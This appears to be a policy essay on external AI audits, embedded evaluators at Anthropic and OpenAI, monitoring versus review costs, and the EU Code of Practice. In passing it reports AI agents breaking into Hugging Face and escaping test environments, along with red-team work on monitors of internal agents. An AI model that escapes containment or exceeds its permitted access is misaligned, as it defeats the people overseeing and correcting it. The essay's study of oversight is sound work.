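In an embedded assessment, the most intensive form of review, outside evaluators work inside a developer with the same kind of access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this approach, which is timing. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model just before its public release, but the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face arose much earlier, during development. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest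 in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

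Both companies have since announced longer arrangements. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

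Such a review can require extensive redactions, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a fair reason, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

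### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

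Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the contract allows. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

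OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it breaks Altman's pledge.

The most serious restriction may be that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models are a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can disclose how the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers will at least know roughly where the gaps are.

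### Should the evaluators stay?

Charnock and colleagues, who mostly work at the research organisation GovAI, want embedded assessments to be continuous. AI developers change their models and internal systems so quickly that findings from a one-off visit may soon be out of date. Evaluators who stay at the company can follow the changes, look into new concerns and test whether a fix worked. After an incident, they can start work without first negotiating access or learning how the company's systems fit together.

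Under this proposal, evaluators would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. If continuous assessment isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

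Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would a waiting period before they can take a job at the company. But a newcomer needs weeks to learn the systems, so frequent rotation would lose some of the advantage of having evaluators stay.

US regulators station permanent inspectors at banks based on size and at nuclear plants based on hazard. Bank examiners stay on site only at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, so Silicon Valley Bank, with $211 billion, would have been far too small to have them. Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, whether its owner is large or small. The nuclear rule seems the better model for AI, since a developer with little revenue could run thousands of capable agents on its own computers. A developer whose models are far from dangerous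 wouldn't need resident inspectors even if it had a billion users, though it would still need other checks.

Inspectors in both industries also have a legal right of entry, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

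The point about authority is the strongest. METR found real weaknesses at Anthropic without it, so authority matters most when a company rejects a finding or wants the evaluators to leave. A company is most likely to do either when the risk is high and a pause would be expensive. Only a law could settle this properly. In the meantime, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body.

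### Time, delay and secrets

The time a review takes may matter more than the auditor's fee. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A six-week review would take up 38% of that interval. A four-month review would outlast it, so customers might already be using the next model when the auditor reports.

Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a month and the company holds it back for a six-week AAL-1 review. The delay postpones about $14 million in sales, while the review fee is at most $600,000. The company would recover some of those sales later, but perhaps not from customers who had chosen a competitor. It could avoid much of the delay by letting the auditor start before training ends and by having governance and security audited between releases. Then only the tests on the final model would have to be done in the weeks before launch.

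Reviews also take up staff time, because employees have to find documents, sit through interviews and explain systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a member of staff to coordinate each assessment. A large developer can spare someone for this, but in a team of twelve, the auditor's questions may go to the person who would otherwise fix the filter.

The risk of exposing secrets is harder to estimate. Evaluators on site will see things unrelated to their task, such as plans for the next model. But the company can control a room in its own building better than a remote connection. It can limit what evaluators take away and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. The evaluators can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved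 know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames to discuss it.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a leak could help a direct rival. A start-up may have more to lose if its only advantage over larger companies is one cheap training method.

### Too few evaluators

Good evaluators need to understand AI models, computer security and how companies make decisions, and some tests also require a biologist or a chemist. Many people with this knowledge work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold some if they disclose them, because a complete ban might leave too few people to do the audits.

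If an AAL-1 review takes three people six weeks, 200 reviews a year would need about 80 full-time evaluators. Permanent teams of six at the five leading developers would need another 30. The total of about 110 is small compared with Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but developers can pay the same people much more to build models. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the work and letting specialists join a team under an experienced lead auditor. They also want some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since small firms might otherwise turn down the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit.

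An auditor may also become too dependent on the developers that pay it. A common rule of thumb in other kinds of auditing is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there may be fewer than seven leading developers for several auditors to share. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

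METR accepts no payment from developers for its risk assessments, only access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it sought about $5 million for each main area of its work in 2026. METR therefore doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still needs developers to give it access.

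Much more money is coming from the industry. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company's share averages at least $200 million a year, or 40 times what METR wanted for one area of work. The investment could relieve the shortage of people, but Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. I would be surprised if critics accepted an evaluator with those interests as the only check on a leading developer.

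### What compulsory audits did to small companies

There is better evidence from accounting than from AI on how compulsory audits affect small companies. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold in the US rule on internal financial controls. The two groups were similar in size, so differences between them probably came from the rule.

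The companies that had to comply paid more for their audits. They also reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers had less freedom to make the accounts look good. Iliev found that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

Investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect, apparently thought it cost small companies more than it was worth. That is a reason for caution about requiring a full audit of every AI start-up. But share prices don't reflect most of the benefits an AI audit is meant to provide. If an auditor finds a fault that would have helped criminals attack a hospital, the hospital gains much more than the developer's shareholders do. Iliev's results are therefore better evidence of the burden of AI audits than of their value.

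### Will audits become box-ticking?

A company can satisfy every written requirement without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: companies work towards whatever the auditor measures, and standards take years to update while AI changes within months. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI ran its planned tests on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have passed the update, because those tests didn't cover sycophancy. Interviews with the expert testers might have revealed that something felt slightly off to them.

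The same objection applies to Illinois's audit, which checks developers partly against frameworks they write themselves. But very flexible rules have the opposite problem, because companies can look for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose standards that set the goals of an audit and leave the methods to the auditor. For example, a standard might require evidence that the filter withstands a skilled attacker but not specify which attacks to test. Auditors could also widen the scope if they found something unexpected. This would make audits harder to game, but the results would depend more on the auditor's skill and honesty.

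They therefore want somebody to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal. A similar body for AI could set standards, inspect auditors' work and take away their credentials. It could also have a second team repeat some audits with the same access. If it repeated one audit in ten at random, an auditor who did ten a year would have a 65% chance of having at least one repeated. This would add roughly 10% to the total cost of auditing and take up some of the scarce evaluators' time. But it would also show how often two competent teams reach the same conclusion, which nobody yet knows for AI.

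Charnock and colleagues focus on what happens after the report. They want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and then report on its progress. A developer could still adopt only the easy ones, but outsiders could see which ones it had left out.

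## Which approach finds more for its cost, and how can they be combined?

Continuous monitoring probably finds more problems per dollar than a compliance-style review, because an automated check costs very little to repeat. But a review can find problems that nobody thought to measure. A developer that can afford only one should usually start with monitoring. If it can afford both, it can also use monitoring to tell when its last review is out of date.

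### The two styles side by side

The table compares the usual form of each style, in which the developer does its own monitoring and an outside auditor does the review.

| Criterion | Continuous monitoring | Compliance-style review | Main basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of detection | Hours to weeks, if the fault affects an indicator | Months | Arithmetic |
| Unforeseen risks | Poor | Better, if the auditor can interview staff and test freely | A few cases |
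| Independence | Low | High, unless the auditor depends on the developer for income | Argument |
| Resistance to gaming | Low, because the developer knows the tests | Moderate, because the auditor can change them | Argument, and some evidence from accounting |
| Fixed cost | Low | About $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Rough estimates |
| Cost per extra user | Small, but it adds up | Close to zero | Arithmetic |
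| Usefulness to outsiders | Low, unless the developer publishes the results | Higher | Argument |

If a fault can appear at any time, a weekly test finds it after three or four days on average. A yearly review finds it after six months on average, plus the time the auditor needs to write the report.

Monitoring can become the more expensive approach at a large company because its cost grows with use, while the auditor's fee would be much the same for a million users or a hundred million. In the earlier example of a filter that scans conversations, people needed 168 hours to check the flags from every million conversations. At $50 an hour and a million conversations a day, that costs about $3.1 million a year, more than many reviews cost. Adding a second filter cut the checking to five hours, or about $91,000 a year.

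There is little evidence on unforeseen risks, and it consists mostly of single cases, such as the GPT-4o testers who sensed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Reviews that find something also get more attention than reviews that don't. Nobody seems to have used both approaches on the same AI developers and counted what each approach found.

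The best evidence on gaming comes from the American rule on financial controls. Companies that had to comply with it reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that outside checks can restrain managers. But accountants have far more settled standards to work with than AI auditors do.

Either approach can also be independent or in-house. An outside evaluator could run the automated tests, and a company's own auditors could do the yearly review.

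### A rough price per fault

Suppose a chatbot develops 20 faults a year, 16 of which affect something the developer measures. Monitoring costs $200,000 a year and catches 80% of those 16. A review costs $500,000 and catches half of all 20. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Option | Faults found | Cost | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | 12.8 | $200,000 | $16,000 |
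| Review alone | 10 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Review, for a developer that already monitors | 3.6 more | $500,000 more | $139,000 |

Monitoring looks like much better value. The review mostly finds faults that monitoring would have caught earlier, but monitoring could never have found two of the 3.6 extra faults.

Counting faults also gives a rude reply the same weight as a company in which nobody has the power to stop a launch. If the unmeasured faults do about 15 times as much harm as the measured ones, adding the review is as good value as the monitoring was. That ratio seems high for a chatbot that drafts dentists' letters but plausible for a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Whether a review is worth adding therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the model is.

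### Matching each check to how fast things change

In the main proposal for combining the styles, Brundage and colleagues would check each part of a developer at a pace that suits how quickly it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor can examine them in depth at regular intervals. Each new release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated checks would cover whatever changes fastest, such as how the model answers requests and the settings of its surrounding software.

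A simple calculation can suggest the intervals between reviews. Suppose a serious lapse in governance happens once every three years on average and does $600,000 of harm a year until somebody finds it, and a governance review costs $100,000. With yearly reviews, the average lapse lasts six months, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year and the total cost is $200,000 a year. Reviewing every six months or every two years would cost $250,000 a year.

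The general formula, which works as long as lapses are much rarer than checks, is

best interval = √(2 × cost of a check × average time between lapses ÷ harm per year from an undetected lapse).

If a chatbot's filter breaks every two weeks on average, does harm at the same yearly rate and costs $60 to check, the best interval between checks is about a day. The large difference between yearly and daily checks comes from both the price of a check and how often lapses occur.

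If harm rises in proportion to the number of users, the formula implies that a developer with four times as many users should halve the interval between governance reviews to six months. After tenfold growth, the interval would be a little under four months.

Releases don't need a formula, because the developer knows when they will happen. Incidents announce themselves too, at least if somebody notices them.

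### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the assumptions behind it, and to lose its status automatically when an important assumption fails.

For the coding chatbot, an auditor might conclude that the filter stops three in four hacking requests. The finding could list four conditions for it to hold: the filter's settings stay the same, the chatbot can't run its own code, its hacking score stays below 40%, and it remains closed to people under 18. The developer then monitors all four. If the company gives the chatbot a tool for running code, anyone who looks up the finding sees that it no longer applies.

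Combining the two approaches makes each more useful, because the monitoring team can use the auditor's list to choose which indicators to track, and the auditor can use the team's alerts to decide when to return. A fixed yearly visit could come months too late or repeat work on a product that had hardly changed.

However, findings may go out of date often. If a finding depends on five independent assumptions and each has a 5% chance of failing in any month, the chance that all five still hold is 77% after one month and only 21% after six. A company whose findings are nearly always out of date may stop paying attention to them.

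Partial retesting would help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, recommends targeted tests after minor changes. It recommends re-evaluating the whole system only after changes such as giving a robot more physical authority or exposing it to new hazards. If the coding chatbot's developer changed one setting in the filter, the auditor could similarly retest the filter without revisiting the findings on governance.

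The period between the lapse and the new assessment also needs a rule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a 14-day deadline for reassessing models that a developer uses internally. The developer would start with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. It would revise the case if the model gained more means, motive or opportunity to do harm, or after a significant unforeseen incident. The update would be comprehensive if the case had largely failed and targeted if only part of it had. The developer would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

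Fourteen days is a short deadline for writing the report, but it could be a long time to keep using a model whose safety case no longer holds. The developer should also decide in advance which uses to suspend if that happens.

### What counts as a material change?

Nearly every scheme of this kind requires a new assessment after a "material", "substantial" or "significant" change, but there is no generally accepted definition of those words for AI models. If the definition is too broad, the developer will spend its time reassessing trivial updates, and if it is too narrow, the developer can release a much more dangerous product under an old assessment.

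*Silent Updates* (2026) would replace the single question with three types of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability:** a large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability would make the change substantial.
- **Drift:** if the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a set amount, the developer would have to update its documentation.
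- **Components:** the developer would have to disclose changes to the surrounding software, such as new instructions, filters or tools, or more computing power for each answer.

The component trigger is the most useful addition, because a new tool can make a model much more dangerous without changing the model. It is also easy to apply, since the developer knows when it has added a tool. The other two triggers need numbers, and those in *Silent Updates* are only illustrations.

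Choosing the thresholds is hard. Suppose a rise of three points on a hacking test counts as material and triggers a full assessment. If each update is compared only with the version before it, ten updates that each add two points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering one. The developer can fix this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that the second update triggers a new one. But on a test as small as Cybench, two lucky results would also do so. A larger test would reduce these false alarms but cost more to run.

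European law on high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, has a related test. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, for example by using it on a different group of patients, or if it is unplanned and affects whether the system complies with the law. The law treats changes the developer planned in advance differently, which helps with systems that keep learning after release.

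A chatbot developer could copy this by agreeing on a list of expected changes with its auditor. For instance, the auditor could approve monthly updates to the model's general knowledge if the hacking score stays below 40%. The developer would have a reason to ask for a very broad list, so the auditor should test the most dangerous combination of changes that the list allows.

Developers can also change the triggers themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026) looks for undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. In one case, a developer announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months but didn't mention that it had dropped a trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective compute. (Anthropic's older policy had a trigger of this kind.) The new schedule may well be better, since a report is due even when nothing seems to have changed. But outsiders who relied on the old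 trigger would have had to compare the old and new frameworks to learn that it was gone.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the fullest working example of a combined approach. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies only to developers of models that pose systemic risk, which usually means models above the EU's compute threshold.

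Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set different schedules for different parts of a developer's work.

| What the developer checks | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model in development or use | Light evaluations, which can be automated | At trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies |
| Model on the market | Monitoring, for example of user feedback and breaches of the rules | Continuously |
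| New model | Full risk assessment | Before release |
| Planned change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Full risk assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| The developer's most capable models | Full risk assessment and updated report | At least every six months |
| Safety framework, and whether staff follow it | Review of the framework | At least every 12 months |
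| Serious incident | First report to the EU's AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The trigger points for light evaluations can depend on time, training compute, access, the stage of development or the tools a model can use. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's scientific standards for full evaluations, but worrying results must lead to a closer look.

The full assessment follows the usual cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. Every developer must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers normally have to involve independent outside evaluators as well as their own. They can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which makes the six-monthly update much cheaper if little has changed.

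The Code also includes a version of findings that lapse. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer may have to update the report and repeat the assessment. Other possible reasons to do so include new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and the discovery that an earlier test was misleading.

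For a change the developer didn't plan, the update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", which is much vaguer than the 14 days in *Risk Reporting*. The chapter also uses "material" and "materially" throughout without defining them. The examples make clear that a new tool could be a material change, but not whether a particular tool is one.

The six-month limit will probably matter most for developers that release models less often. If a leading company releases a major model roughly every 110 days, it will often finish a new full assessment before the last one is six months old. The Code also waives the update if the model hasn't changed in any relevant way or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

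A model that a company uses only internally could go longer without close examination. The Code requires light evaluations during development, but the full assessment isn't due until the model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the full assessment could have come too late for such an incident.

### Relief for models like those already judged safe

The Code gives some relief for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer picks a reference model and must show three things about the new one:

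- It doesn't create any materially different ways for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It has no other known differences that would materially raise the risk.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for the new model. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. It must still do its own assessment before release.

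This is sensible in principle, because a developer that makes a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed chatbot shouldn't have to pay for the same investigation twice. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

The relief has two weaknesses. First, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference even if nobody fully assessed it, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the Code doesn't clearly stop a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next. Five models in a row could each be slightly more capable than the one before, and the last could be considerably more capable than the one that outside evaluators tested.

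A start-up will get less from this relief than an established developer. The developer must know the reference model very well and, if another company made it, must have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights. A start-up with no earlier model of its own therefore can't claim that its model is no more dangerous than a competitor's closed model. This requirement is stricter than the approach of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that compares its models with other companies' on public benchmarks.

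### What small and mid-sized companies get

The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. Small mid-caps are the next size up. The Code lets both groups simplify some of the work:

| Task | Larger developers | Small companies and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each model | Full detail | Less detail, where size and capacity require it |
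| Oversight of risk | A board committee or independent body | One board member is enough |
| Checking the risk process | An executive who doesn't also run research or products | One person in senior management |
| Assurance for the board | Somebody with an internal audit team or equivalent | The board reviews the process itself from time to time |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with some exceptions | Same rule, but the AI Office may help |

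The governance arrangements are one way to satisfy the Code, and a developer can propose others. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* added a detailed checklist for dividing risk responsibilities, and uses proportionality as one of its guides to interpretation.

The Code lets small developers do less paperwork and involve fewer managers, but they must still test whether their models are dangerous. This is a good rule, since the harm from a cyberattack doesn't depend on the size of the company that built the model.

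The remaining burden could still be heavy. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks. If two people spent that long on each of the four compulsory risks, the work would take 160 person-days, or eight people for a month. That is two-thirds of a team of 12, but about 0.15% of Anthropic's staff.

Few teams that small will face this soon. Magic's $4 million training run used about a tenth of the compute in the EU's threshold, so a run that crossed it might cost the company around $40 million. But companies that don't need the reliefs can also qualify for them. A laboratory with 200 employees, no sales and $1.5 billion to spend on research could easily afford an internal auditor, yet it could count as a small company because its turnover is below €50 million.

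### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that the first list included no Chinese companies, and the September list didn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

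The safety chapter applies less widely than the number of signatures suggests. Many signatories are smaller companies that may have no model with systemic risk, and the Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of developers.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Like every other developer that hasn't signed, it must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. The AI Office has also allowed for a gradual start. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission acknowledges that signatories may need time to put all the measures in place, especially those on cybersecurity.

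### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the year to September would be about $1 billion. For a start-up with €10 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be €15 million, or one and a half times its annual revenue.

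The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. He found the office very cooperative before August, but now thinks it expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

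The first serious test concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open this month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may apply to models a company never releases. Herbosch thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but warns that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). If the Act doesn't cover internal models, Europe's combined system will leave out some of the most dangerous models.

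The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, 36 people with no other duties could do nearly 60 such studies a year. That would be enough to examine all four compulsory risks at ten developers once a year, but it would leave little time for incidents, complaints or reading companies' reports.

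### Too heavy or too loose?

Meta said the Code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI also accused the EU of overreach, but it signed the safety chapter, so its main objections were presumably to the chapters on copyright and transparency. A small developer would have more reason to complain than either company, because the testing takes up a much larger share of its staff's time.

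Other critics think developers have too much freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies test for biological risk in such different ways that the AI Office can't easily compare the results. Most tests also focus on the public version of a model. They less consistently cover programmes that give selected users special access, which can change the biological risk considerably. The AI Office has little information about how developers follow up worrying results before or after release.

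Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive, and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices, so that outsiders can see what each company decided without the EU dictating the answer. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

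Both criticisms can be right, because the Code can be too expensive for a small company and too vague for a large one. The AI Office could reduce both problems by publishing a short list of standard light tests and stating how much the score on each must change to count as material. Small developers would no longer have to design their own triggers, and large ones would have less room to choose convenient ones. The office would have to revise the list often as models improve.

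## What should a developer do at each stage of its growth?

Until regulators publish standard tests, developers will keep setting most of the rules themselves. Their published safety frameworks are mostly vague, but a growing company can find something worth copying for nearly every part of its own programme. It should do more risk assessment as its models become more hazardous and more people use them. From its first release, it should have a test for severe capabilities, a way to report incidents, and a named person who can stop a release.

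### What developers have published

Twenty companies have signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a safety framework. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for released models and some kind of accountability. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight give conditions for halting development.

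METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed but had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two signatories, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues' work on risk management. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

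The twelve companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the rest scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6% for measures against losing control of a model, and zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

These are low marks against a demanding standard, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. A company could also do good work that it never describes.

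### Do bigger companies score better?

The five companies with the most capable models at the time (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) averaged 25%, and the other seven averaged 15%. But being large doesn't seem to help much. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all very large companies or parts of one, averaged less than 19%, while Anthropic and OpenAI averaged more than 33%. Two start-ups, Magic and Cohere, scored 11% and 8%.

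Companies behind the frontier made some of the best individual commitments and had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 promised a yearly outside audit and set up a risk committee that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, so there is reason for some caution about its high marks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best version of every commitment would score 54%, three times the median. But copying the words takes little effort, and companies with less capable models may also find it easier to promise things they don't expect to have to do soon.

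### The picture in late 2026

Several frameworks have changed since then. NAVER scored 90% for its testing schedule, but its 2026 framework no longer includes that schedule. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it published its reasons at length.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. Expert reviewers graded each company's framework as part of a wider assessment. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The table compares the reviewers' grades with those in the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. The percentages are from Stelling and colleagues.

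| Developer | Framework score | Governance part of the score | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D+ | D |
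| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | – | – |
| NAVER | 10% | 18% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | – | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | – | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral AI | – | – | – | F |

The last four companies had still not published a full framework. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework for any model that poses systemic risk, so it may have an unpublished one.

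Some newer labs have a lot of money and have published little about safety. FutureSearch estimates that Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, Reflection AI about $4.6 billion and Thinking Machines more than $2 billion. None of them was on METR's December 2025 list. Thinking Machines plans to publish a detailed framework. Reflection AI has advertised for a safety lead to act as a "critical gatekeeper" for its open-weight releases, which is a good start if the person hired can actually block a release.

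### One company at four sizes

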